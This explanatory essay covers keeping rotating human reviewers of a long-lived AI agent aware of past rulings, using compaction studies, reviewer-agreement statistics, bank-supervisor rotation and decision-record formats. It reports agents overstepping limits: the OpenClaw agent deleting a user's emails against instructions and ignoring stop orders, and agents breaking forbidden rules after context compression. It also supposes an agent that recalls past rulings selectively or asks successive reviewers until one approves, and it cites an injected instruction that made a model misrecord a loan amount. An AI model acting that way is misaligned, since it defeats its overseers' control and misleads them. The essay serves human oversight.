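# Keeping Human Reviewers Informed of Past Rulings on a Long-Lived AI Agent

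## Persistent agents, changing reviewers and the rulings between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands, sending email or placing orders, instead of only answering questions. A persistent agent is one whose behaviour depends on information it has kept from earlier sessions. Usually a person, called the reviewer, has authority to approve, refuse or correct what the agent does. Each approval, refusal, correction or condition the reviewer gives is a ruling.

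The agent can stay in service for months or years, while its reviewers work shifts, change jobs and forget things. Rotation means replacing one reviewer with another, whether at the end of a shift, a posting or a job. This section is about what happens to rulings after the reviewers who made them leave. No published study appears to follow successive reviewers of one persistent agent, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence from experiments on agents and on the people who approve their actions (mostly from 2025 and 2026), some game theory, and the experience of human institutions whose inspectors rotate.

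An imaginary purchasing agent has worked for a manufacturing company for 18 months, matching invoices to orders, updating supplier records and preparing payments. Its reviewers come from the finance department on three-month postings, and the current one, the sixth, has never met the second. In the agent's fifth month, the second reviewer ruled that whenever a supplier's bank details change, someone must telephone the supplier to confirm them before any money goes to the new account. The ruling was meant to prevent a common fraud in which an email imitates a supplier and asks for payment to a different account.

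### What a persistent agent stores

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives a three-part test for such systems. The agent must keep its identity across sessions and restarts, hold lasting information of its own that it can change, and be able to use that information in later actions. An agent that wakes once a day passes if what it kept from earlier days shapes what it does today, while one that runs continuously fails if it wipes everything between requests. One of the survey's examples, a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions and operators, is in a similar position to the purchasing agent.

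Most people would call the notes in this store memory. The purchasing agent's notes might cover which suppliers deliver late and which manager signs for what. Ding and colleagues also include permissions, lists of unfinished tasks, credentials for outside systems, conditions that trigger an action (reorder when stock runs low), records of who changed what, and commitments. A commitment such as an order or a payment takes effect outside the agent and is often hard to undo, so someone who later questions it needs to be able to trace it to the note or permission behind it. Most of the research is on storing and retrieving these items. Only 72 of the 435 works deal with what entitles a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offer any way to roll one back.

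*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates persistent memory from persistent authority, meaning credentials or permission to act that outlast the original exchange, and treats persistent authority as a different kind of risk. An out-of-date note may mislead the agent, but an out-of-date permission lets it go ahead, perhaps on a live system whose rules have since changed. The paper also cautions that public evidence is much stronger for agents finishing bounded tasks than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months. That caution applies to nearly every experiment on agent memory so far.

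### How a reviewer makes a ruling

Most rulings are small, such as the permissions reviewers give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files without asking, but asks before it edits a file or runs a command in the shell, the text interface through which programs control a computer. If a reviewer answers a shell request with "Yes, don't ask again", the program saves a permanent rule for that command in that project to a settings file. Anthropic says the rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The same answer to a file edit lasts only until the session ends. The permanent rule is a standing approval, which covers future actions as well as the one requested, but the click that creates it doesn't record a reason.

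OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control by text message. *Exec approvals*, a page of its documentation, lists what the approval window shows: the command, the folder it will run in, the agent's identifier, the location of the program, and details of the host machine and policy. The reviewer can allow the command once, allow it always, or deny it. The request fails if nobody answers in time, and OpenClaw also denies it by default when no approval window is available. The list does not include earlier reviewers' decisions on similar commands.

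Reviewers usually give corrections and conditions another way, by typing them into the conversation in ordinary language. The telephone ruling would most likely have started as one of these messages. So the sixth reviewer may see a single request, to change a supplier's account number and pay an invoice, with buttons for yes and no, while the agent may hold 18 months of earlier requests and the answers to them.

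### Memory power asymmetry

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, call this kind of structural power imbalance "memory power asymmetry". It arises when one party to a relationship is far better able than the other to record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history. That party can then choose which parts of the history to bring up and how to interpret them. The asymmetry follows from how the system stores information, so it requires no bad intent, and in principle it can favour either side.

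They propose four mechanisms that turn better memory into power. Strategic memory deployment is the selective recall of past episodes to influence a present decision. The purchasing agent could cite in its request the three times a reviewer waived a check and omit the one time a reviewer insisted on it. Narrative control means that whoever holds the searchable archive can settle what happened, because the other side has only recollection to set against it. Even writing a routine summary ("reviewers normally approve this supplier") exercises some of this control. Dependence asymmetry grows as people leave the remembering to the system, until they need its records far more than it needs theirs. Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual build-up of detailed knowledge about where and how a person can be influenced. The purchasing agent might learn, for example, which reviewers approve requests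 with little scrutiny late on a Friday.

Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual, offering propositions to test but no data, and it concerns consumers dealing with firms. It fits the case of a workplace reviewer imperfectly, for two reasons. In their setting, the firm behind the AI gains from the imbalance, whereas the purchasing agent and its reviewer serve the same company and nobody obviously benefits. They also distinguish their idea from ordinary information asymmetry because both parties were present for the history in question, but the sixth reviewer was absent for the first fifteen months. That reviewer is worse off than a forgetful consumer, having no memory of the period to prompt, but part of the problem is therefore a simple lack of information, which somebody could supply.

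A more serious difficulty is with Dorri and Zwick's premise that AI systems retain information by default and forget only when deliberately engineered to. The premise is fair for logs on a disk but much less reliable for the instructions an agent acts on.

### Agents lose instructions too

A language model works from a context window, a limited stretch of text that holds its instructions, the conversation and whatever the agent has read. When the window is nearly full, the software around the model typically has a model summarize the older text, then discards that text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, or context compression. Afterward, the agent can no longer see anything the summary left out.

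The best-known case dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message ended "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026, on his weblog). Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that the same workflow had run without trouble on a test inbox for weeks. The real inbox was far larger, and by Yue's account its size triggered compaction, the instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it by sending messages from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported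 attempt to delete them.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it probably covers only part of what happened. A lost instruction would explain the first deletion, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after several orders to stop that were only minutes old. *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, a TechRadar opinion piece, adds that the agent told Yue, when she asked afterwards, that it did remember her instruction.

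Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent an inbox, the same kind of instruction and a history long enough to force compression, then prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compression but deleted email without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those, so losing the instruction made a violation more likely but not certain. Repeating the instruction straight after compression reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

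Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a broader test of seven models over 1,323 episodes, each a single session. In the main comparison, the model receives a rule, does a stretch of ordinary work, and then gets a request that the rule forbids. No model broke a rule with the full history in view, but after one compression the violation rate averaged 30%. Each of these two figures is based on 189 episodes, and the remaining episodes cover other conditions. The rate after compression ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

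Chen's evidence that the agent breaks a rule because compression dropped it from the summary is fairly convincing. Three judge models voted on whether the rule was still in the summaries from 81 compression episodes. The agent never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did so 40% of the time when the summary had lost it, close to the 37% (28 of 75) in the inbox experiment. Restoring the missing rule to a summary by hand also cut one model's violations from 60% to zero.

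Compression raised the violation rate by 6 percentage points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as refusing to destroy a live database. It raised the rate by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation and by 43 points for a ban on purchases above $100. Nothing in a model's training requires it to telephone about bank details, so the purchasing agent's rule belongs with those that compression affects most.

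The rule's location also made a difference. Chen found no added violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software in this test left out of the compression. Violations rose by 50 points when a user had typed the rule into the conversation, and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. The memory result seems to conflict with the end of the OpenClaw story, where the agent wrote Yue's rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the contents of this file survive compaction. Both are probably right. The file stays on the disk, but a copy of it in the context window can be compressed like other text there, so the rule stays in effect only if the software reads the file again.

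Chen's set-up was severe, with short sessions and tight limits on summary length. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. However, four successive rounds of compression raised the violation rate from zero to 78%, and an agent in its eighteenth month may have been through hundreds of rounds.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They extracted 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, checked each against the next summary, and found that 81% survived. Wang and colleagues had found an average of only 17%, but in most of their tests they planted a single sentence in about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of other material and relied mainly on smaller models to write the summaries. The 81% is the better guide to practice, though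 it averages over very different kinds of instruction. Summaries dropped about 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work, and 37% of those on what to leave alone. According to Salle and colleagues, this gap arises because an agent can recover the description of a product by re-reading its own files, while an instruction about conduct often exists only in the conversation.

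"Telephone before you pay" is an instruction about how to work. If every summary had the same 36% risk of dropping it, it would have about a one in four chance of surviving three summaries. This assumption is crude, since a rule that survives one summary may well be more likely to survive the next, and models differ a lot. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Salle and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may simply write better summaries.

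Better summaries would not solve the whole problem. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe "behavioral state decay", in which information an agent needs fails to influence its decisions even though it may still be in the context window. In one of the paper's examples, reported in The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, an agent recognises a constraint early on but later breaks it while fixing an unrelated bug. Adding a second agent that issued well-timed reminders raised the success rate on a set of command-line tasks by about 8 percentage points. Such decay might also explain why an OpenClaw agent that could repeat Yue's instruction had not followed it, but the agent's reply to a leading question is weak evidence of what was in its context window when it acted.

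### Uneven memory

The usual danger, then, is that the agent and its reviewers keep different parts of the same history. The agent most reliably keeps what is stored in files and settings, such as open tasks, supplier records, credentials and standing approvals, and least reliably keeps the typed condition on how to use them. When a reviewer leaves, the reasons for the ruling are lost, including the memory of the forged email that prompted it, and the successor starts without knowing the ruling or the reasons.

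Suppose the second reviewer clicked "always allow" for the command that updates supplier records and, at the same time, typed the condition about telephoning. The approval was saved in a settings file, but the condition was recorded only in the conversation. A year later the approval is still in force, but the condition may have been lost in one of many successive summaries, and the person who would notice works in another department. Alternatively, the agent may still have the condition on file and hold up a payment because of it, while the sixth reviewer, who has never heard of the rule and has an impatient supplier on the line, tells it to go ahead.

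That second case is a contradiction, in which one reviewer overturns another's ruling without knowing that it exists. Two other problems have the same cause. A repeat request is a request on a matter already ruled on, with no relevant new fact. For example, the purchasing agent asks the fourth reviewer whether an email from the supplier will do instead of a call, and later asks the fifth the same question. The agent may have lost the first answer, or it may have kept it and be seeking a different one, and the fifth reviewer cannot tell which. Loosening is when approval standards steadily shift towards permitting more. One reviewer requires the call for every change of bank details, the next requires it only for large sums, and the one after that accepts a confirming email, each treating the previous reviewer's practice as the normal starting point.

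## Measuring how often reviewers contradict one another

The purchasing agent's sixth reviewer never heard of the second reviewer's ruling, so can't report having overturned it. Asking reviewers whether they contradict one another will therefore reveal very few contradictions, and managers tend to greatly underestimate how much reviewers disagree. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes a survey in which 828 senior executives guessed how much expert judgements vary, with a median answer of 10%. When two of the researchers measured this at an insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters valuing identical claims.

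Such disagreement is called noise if it has no consistent direction, so that the next reviewer is as likely to be stricter than the last as more lenient. (Loosening does have a direction, and calls for a different test using fixed reference cases.)

### The blind repeat test

A customer of a financial services firm once measured noise by accident. As Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues recount in *Noise*, the customer sent one application to two of the firm's offices, where staff were supposed to follow the same guidelines. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. A blind repeat test does the same thing on purpose, with cases that somebody has already decided:

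1. Draw a random sample of requests from the agent's log, say 200, each of which a reviewer approved or refused.
2. Reassemble what that reviewer had to go on, including the request, the documents and the conversation around it.
3. Remove the ruling, the reviewer's name and anything else that gives the outcome away, such as a later payment to the new account.
4. Give each case to a reviewer who didn't decide it, without letting reviewers see one another's answers.
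5. Count the cases in which the new ruling contradicts the old one, and divide by the number of cases.

The company can measure how often reviewers contradict one another without knowing which rulings are right. Collins points out in a blog post on measuring noise that two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right. The company has to leave out cases where its policy has changed since the first ruling, because a different ruling may now be correct.

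The second step is the most likely to go wrong. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026), a research note on criminal sentencing, criticises earlier studies for giving judges short hypothetical cases with little detail and nothing at stake. A one-line summary of a bank-details request would have the same fault. Reviewers would fill the gaps with different assumptions, and the test would count those as differences of judgement.

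Two additions take little extra work. The first is to repeat some questions to see whether each reviewer agrees with their own earlier answer, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did with five questions. A reviewer who contradicts themselves a tenth of the time will also contradict colleagues, however good the records are. The second is to include borderline cases and report agreement on them separately. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) did this when two professionals judged the outputs of phone-operating agents in a sample of 200 cases, 40 of them borderline. The annotators could also flag a case as ambiguous, and a third expert settled doubtful cases only after the agreement figures had been computed.

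With 200 cases and a contradiction rate of 25%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one, but not to rank individual reviewers.

Existing records can sometimes be used to measure disagreement without running a test. *Judicial Errors Evidence from Refugee Appeals* used the multiple stages of decision in Canadian refugee appeals to calculate that judges would disagree on at least 17% of all appeals, in a system that approved only 14%. An agent's log contains similar evidence wherever the agent put the same request to two reviewers. However, those pairs are a biased sample, because an agent has more reason to ask again after a refusal than after an approval.

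### How much disagreement to expect

Suppose each reviewer, deciding independently, approves a borderline request with probability p. Two reviewers contradict each other when one approves and the other refuses. Either of them could be the one who approves, so the probability of a contradiction is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.3 this is 42%. It peaks at 50% when reviewers are evenly divided, and it is still 18% when nine reviewers in ten would approve.

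A persistent agent may put the request to more than two people. If six reviewers ruled on it in turn, each approving with probability p = 0.3, they would all refuse with probability 0.7⁶, about 12%, and would almost never all approve. The agent would therefore have an 88% chance of receiving contradictory rulings, even if every reviewer was careful.

Most requests are clear-cut. An invoice that matches its order, for example, has a p close to 1. The contradiction rate for a whole log is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all its requests. If one request in ten is borderline, with a p of 0.3, and the rest are clear, the test returns a reassuring 4.2%. The rate is still 42% on the borderline requests, which are the only ones where review matters much. This is a good reason to draw extra borderline cases and report them separately.

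### Agreement beyond chance

A raw agreement rate can also flatter reviewers who aren't reading. Two people who each approve 95% of requests at random will agree 90.5% of the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas for two versions, Cohen's for a pair of reviewers and Fleiss' for a larger group. Fleiss' kappa is

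κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the proportion of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over the cases, and Pₑ is the proportion that would agree if the group gave out the same mix of answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The guide describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, though these are only conventions.

Suppose three reviewers rule on ten requests. All three approve six, all three refuse one, and they split two to one in favour of approval on the other three. Each unanimous case scores 1, and each split case scores 1/3 because only one of its three pairs agrees. P is therefore (7 + 1)/10 = 0.8. Of the 30 rulings, 24 are approvals, so Pₑ = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa is much lower than P because most of the 80% agreement would be expected by chance.

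In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three reviewers each labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or blocked. The set was deliberately heavy on hard cases, such as installing a software package, deploying to a test server or running a disguised deletion command. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so those two disagreed on at least 42 actions, about a third of the set.

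These reviewers were language models prompted to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer, which Turan describes as a proxy for human annotators. Since the prompts told them to differ in their attitude to risk, the 0.52 figure partly reflects the prompts. It suggests that many agent actions have no obvious label, but it's weak evidence of how often real staff would disagree.

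In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students independently labelled 156 proposed actions by agents that handle files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. They worked in different random orders and saw no model's answers. For 20% to 26% of the actions, pairs of students disagreed about whether the agent should go ahead, and the three were split on 53 actions in total. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.54. The students agreed even less about the reason for holding an action back (a need for permission, a missing fact, or harm).

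Students differed in how much weight they gave to whether the user had asked for an action, which helps to explain the disagreement. Some of the actions came in pairs that differed only in this respect. In one pair, an agent moves a meeting after being told either to move it or only to review the calendar for conflicts. When the action went beyond the instruction, one student's approvals fell by 8 percentage points and another's by 58, though both had read the same facts and definitions.

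Deciding when to interrupt a running agent seems to be even harder. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three people used the same written criteria to flag points for intervention in a 56-action attempt to fix a software bug. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.05). One annotator had at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, apparently after misunderstanding the task, and had to start again with clearer instructions.

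Yet raw agreement between pairs averaged 73% in Modgil's test, close to the 77% in Pochampally's. The alphas differ so much because Modgil's annotators left most actions unflagged, so chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, against roughly 50% for the students. Chance agreement will also be high among reviewers who approve nearly everything. A company should report the raw contradiction rate alongside kappa, because a low kappa may result from a shortage of refusals as well as from real confusion.

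*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* reported better agreement, with a 95% confidence interval for kappa of 0.69 to 0.85 over the whole sample. Its annotators had experience in product operations and a written safety protocol for each case, which may have helped, but their task was also different. None of these tests used rulings that working reviewers had made on a deployed agent. For hard cases, a contradiction rate of 20% to 25% is a reasonable first guess, which a company should quickly replace with the result of its own test.

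### Banks with alternating supervisors

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers take turns over many years comes from American banking. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied state-chartered US banks. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on six components such as capital, earnings and management quality.

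The rotation creates a natural experiment because a fixed schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. A bank that can choose its supervisor may choose a lenient one, so a simple comparison of state and federal ratings could reflect differences between the banks as well as between the supervisors. The rotation let Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compare each bank with itself under the two kinds of supervisor, using about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination were in the rotation, so the results apply to banks that were already in reasonable health.

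Federal supervisors were consistently tougher than state supervisors. The paper summarizes the difference as federal supervisors downgrading banks almost twice as often. The pooled counts are 3,665 federal downgrades and 2,281 state downgrades, a ratio of 1.6. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the ratio rises to 2.2. The gap appeared in all six components and was widest for management, the component that leaves most to the examiner's discretion.

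State supervisors then undid part of this, making 55% of the upgrades. In a typical sequence, the first federal examination raised the net chance of a downgrade by about 7 percentage points, and the state examination after it lowered that chance by 5 points. The average rating therefore follows a saw-tooth pattern over successive examinations.

A worse rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and restrict its access to central bank lending. During federal periods, banks held slightly more capital, acknowledged more bad loans and reported lower profits. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. These effects were small, but leniency was associated with larger losses later. If a bank's federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual, it was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress.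 Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues caution that this does not prove leniency caused the distress, though it fits their view that leniency delayed corrective action.

Incentives and resources are the explanations for this pattern that fit the data. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and federal ones was around 50% wider, which suggests that state supervisors were protecting local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The data didn't support corruption as a cause, including leniency by examiners hoping for jobs at banks. Poor records don't explain the pattern either, because federal and state authorities had been arranging to share examination results since the 1980s, and the rotation depended on each accepting the other's reports.

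Alternating reviewers of a persistent agent can reverse one another for years even when they can see the past rulings. The purchasing agent's reviewers, for example, could come alternately from the finance department, which answers for fraud losses, and the purchasing department, which wants suppliers paid. Even then, a perfect record of the telephone ruling might not stop the purchasing reviewers from waiving it.

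The comparison has limits. A bank changes between examinations, so any one upgrade after a downgrade may be correct, and only the average over thousands of banks shows that the supervisors differ. A request in an agent's log, however, stays the same when a second reviewer looks at it. The federal-state gap also runs in one direction, so it is not noise. And it is a gap between two institutions, whereas the purchasing agent's reviewers all belong to one department.

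Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, come closer to that situation by comparing individual examiners within the same region and period. They estimate that a bank deserving a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of receiving a 3 or worse because of who was assigned to it, and a 5% chance of receiving a 1. Examiners gave about half the weight to their impression of the management. Examiners also differed in how they weighted the other components, so two could agree on every component and still disagree on the final rating, much as the students disagreed about unrequested actions.

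Even so, the part of a rating that the accounts couldn't explain helped predict which banks would deteriorate. *Weighted Noise*, a revised version of the paper, concludes that moderate limits on how examiners weight subjective components improve accuracy and reduce disagreement. Zero is therefore probably not a sensible target for a company's contradiction rate.

### Missing records or differing judgement

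A company that finds a high contradiction rate still has to find out why its reviewers contradict one another. It can do this by running the test again with the earlier ruling and its reasons attached to each case. The company should randomly assign reviewers to the versions with and without this information, and no reviewer should see the same case twice.

Suppose that, with 200 cases in each version, reviewers contradict the earlier ruling 24% of the time when they can't see it and 7% when they can. The difference of 17 percentage points, give or take 7, is the share of requests on which a record would have prevented a contradiction. In the remaining 7%, reviewers know about the ruling and reject it. Better records won't help with those, so the company has to look at its policy, its training or, as with the banks, what its reviewers stand to gain. If the two rates had been 24% and 22%,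 building a register of rulings would have been mostly a waste of money.

The 17 points may partly reflect deference, since a reviewer may follow an earlier ruling without being persuaded by it. (A later section covers experiments that show precedents to decision-makers.) A third version of the test can partly separate the effect of information from that of the ruling by giving reviewers the facts behind the ruling but not the ruling itself. For the purchasing agent, reviewers would see the forged email that led the second reviewer to insist on a telephone call. If contradictions fall from 24% to 10% when reviewers see only the facts, they mostly lacked information. If contradictions fall only when reviewers see the ruling, they are either accepting its reasoning or copying it.

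To check whether reviewers are simply copying the attached rulings, the company can include a few cases whose ruling is plainly wrong, such as an approval to pay a new account based on an unverified email. No payment should depend on the answers, and the company should tell reviewers afterwards which rulings were false. If reviewers follow the false rulings about as often as the real ones, much of the apparent improvement is copying, and a register would spread the second reviewer's mistakes as efficiently as it would spread the telephone rule.

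## Writing a ruling that a later reviewer can apply

The second reviewer's message to the agent may have been as short as "ring them before you pay". That was enough because the reviewer had the suspicious email open and knew which supplier and invoice the message was about. The sixth reviewer, finding it in a log, has to guess why it was sent and whether it applied to one payment or to all of them.

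Software teams have this problem whenever developers leave. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), the engineer Michael Nygard pointed out that a newcomer who finds an old decision without its reasons can only accept or change it blindly. His remedy was the architecture decision record, a page or two about a single decision, kept alongside the team's code. A decision register, the organised record of rulings that reviewers consult, needs similar entries, with a few extra fields because it deals with an agent's requests.

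### The fields of an entry

A full entry for the telephone ruling might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | An email in the name of Calder Pumps gave a new bank account. The sender's address differed by one letter from the one on file. |
| Request as made | The agent asked to change the account and pay invoice 2207, for $18,400. Email and invoice attached. |
| Decision | Refused until someone has telephoned the supplier. |
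| Reason | Anyone can imitate a supplier's email. A call may delay payment by a day or two, which we accept. |
| Scope | Any payment to an account we have not used for that supplier before. Changes of address or contact name are outside it. |
| Conditions | A member of the finance staff makes the call, to a number we held before the request arrived. |
| Authority | The second reviewer, for this payment. The head of finance, for later ones. |
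| Versions | Payments policy 3; the agent's model and software on that date. |
| Review date | Twelve months from the ruling. |
| Outcome | Two days later, Calder Pumps told us it had not changed banks. |

The record of a request needs to include the original documents because an agent's account of a case can be wrong. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) tested a system that records each decision before an agent's action takes effect. In a simulated lending office, an instruction hidden in one application led the model to record a request for €40,000 as one for €4,000, and the automatic checks received only the smaller figure. The entry must also link the decision to the exact request, because Arslan found a defect in the same system that let a person's approval of 100 count as approval of 1,000,000.

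A successor can use the reason to judge how widely the ruling applies and how easily it can change. The GDS Way's *Documenting architecture decisions*, guidance for British government software teams, contrasts a choice made for expediency, which a later team can safely change, with one that had causes outside the project. If the second reviewer had insisted on a call only because Calder Pumps' email was down that week, the ruling would not have applied to any other supplier, but the risk of a forged email applies to all of them.

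A ruling's scope works best when it is based on the feature that made the case dangerous. In an example from *MetaPermit* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, a user asks an agent to refund a friend. The rule blocks a transfer if the recipient doesn't match the user's request, so it allows the refund but stops a payment to a substituted account. A ban on all transfers would have stopped the refund too. Exceptions also need stated limits. In a run from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by persistent agents, an agent released a payment under an exception meant for a different kind of case.

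The authority field matters most when a ruling reaches beyond one case. Under the UK government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework* (2025), a team lead can settle matters that affect only that team, but a decision that sets a precedent for future work goes to a departmental board. A reviewer on a three-month posting may likewise be entitled to refuse one payment without being entitled to bind every successor. (Who may edit the entry afterwards is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

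Policy versions let a later reviewer judge an old ruling by the rules in force when it was made. The model version matters because an approval often depends on how well a particular model performed. If a reviewer let the agent match small invoices unaided after months of accurate work, changing the model removes part of the grounds for that approval. A review date makes someone look at the ruling again even if nothing has gone wrong. The Western Australian government sets the review date for its own architecture decisions one year after the date of the record (WA Government, 2026).

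### Decision Memory and architecture decision records

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes a record called Decision Memory for organisations whose staff and models both change. It has eleven fields: the case, the model's recommendation, the final decision, the action taken, the observed outcome, the reason for any override or exception, the supporting sources, the jurisdiction and authority, the versions of the model and policy, the accountable reviewer, and the dates. Nygard's record has five: title, context, decision, status and consequences.

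Most of the differences arise because Sarker's record describes one case, while Nygard's describes a choice that governs later work. Decision Memory records the recommendation, decision and action separately, which shows when a reviewer overruled the model and when the agent departed from the reviewer's decision. Nygard's format has no place to record either. It does, however, have a status field that marks a decision as superseded and links to its replacement, and the team keeps the old record.

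Nygard's "consequences" are the effects, including unwelcome ones, that the decision-maker predicts in writing at the time of the decision, whereas Sarker's "outcome" is what somebody observes later. A register needs both. The telephone entry, for example, records that a call may delay payment by a day or two. When an impatient supplier complains to the sixth reviewer about the delay, the reviewer can see that the company expected and accepted it, so the complaint isn't a new reason to drop the rule.

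Neither format has a separate field for scope or conditions, which a later reviewer needs when a new request differs from the old one. Both also have little evidence behind them. Sarker has not tested Decision Memory in a working organisation, and warns that human overrides can be wrong and shouldn't count as ground truth without review. Cognitect had used Nygard's format for about three months, during which six to ten developers rotated through its projects. All of them said they appreciated the context, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they made better decisions.

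Long forms take more work to fill in. In *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026), 33 software engineering students documented one decision with Nygard's template and another with a longer one called MADR. Nygard's template scored higher overall, with a median of about 0.8 against 0.7, though some students thought MADR left less ambiguity. The score mostly reflected how easily students could fill in a template and whether they would recommend it, and nobody tested whether a later reader could apply the finished record.

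Teams also give up on keeping records. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues found in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* that about half the GitHub projects with architecture decision records had no more than five. A reviewer who handles dozens of requests a day won't fill in ten fields for each, and shouldn't have to. Software can fill in the request, documents, versions, date and reviewer's name, so the reviewer needs to write just the reason, scope and conditions, and only for rulings likely to matter again.

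### Why refusals need full entries

Permission systems tend to preserve approvals better than refusals. OpenClaw's approval window, for instance, has an option to always allow a command but none to always refuse it. A register that recorded only approvals would mislead later reviewers. If reviewers approved a certain kind of borderline request 30% of the time, then after 100 such requests the register would hold 30 approvals and none of the 70 refusals. A new reviewer would conclude that such requests had always been approved.

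Refusals are also harder to reconstruct afterwards, because a refused payment may leave no record, while an approved one appears in the bank's records. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026), an engineer's account of correcting AI assistants, describes a "deterrence paradox" in which a rule that works perfectly leaves no trace, because the error never happens. The outcome field can be biased in the same way. The entries for approvals are reassuring ("paid, no complaint"), but nobody learns what a refused payment would have led to unless someone follows it up. In the telephone case, one call to Calder Pumps established that the refusal had prevented a fraud.

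Some existing formats record refusals as decisions. The MADR template, in ADR's *Markdown Any Decision Records*, includes "rejected" among its statuses, and Arslan's system stores the grounds and the policy version with every verdict, including refusals. A reviewer who refuses a request should also record what would change the answer. If the reason was that nobody had telephoned, the agent can reasonably ask again after a call, but if the reason was that the supplier was under investigation, asking again after a call would be a repeat request.

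### The point decided and remarks in passing

Courts that follow precedent distinguish the point a case decided from remarks the judge made along the way. Lower courts must follow the point decided, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, but they may disregard the remarks, called *obiter dicta*.

Suppose the second reviewer had written a slightly longer message: "Ring them before you pay. For small amounts an email back would probably do." The invoice was for $18,400. Nobody had asked about small amounts, and the reviewer had not considered what a fraudster could do with a run of small invoices. One way to test whether a ruling depended on a remark is to suppose the remark was wrong and ask whether the ruling would have been the same. Here it would have been, so the ruling did not depend on the sentence about small amounts.

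An agent that stores the whole message may treat both sentences as instructions, and a summary could easily turn "would probably do" into definite permission. The agent might then mistakenly tell the fourth reviewer that an earlier reviewer had approved confirmation by email. To prevent this, whoever writes the entry can put only the point decided in the decision field and the remark in a note, labelled as an opinion on a question that had not yet come up. Later reviewers may find the opinion useful, but they are free to disagree with it.

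### From a ruling on one case to a rule

When the second reviewer refused to pay Calder Pumps, they also set a rule for every later change of bank details. These are separate decisions, and a reviewer may intend only the refusal. Some software sets such a rule automatically. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that update their policies from a user's individual choices without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. They object that a one-time decision may not suit all future circumstances.

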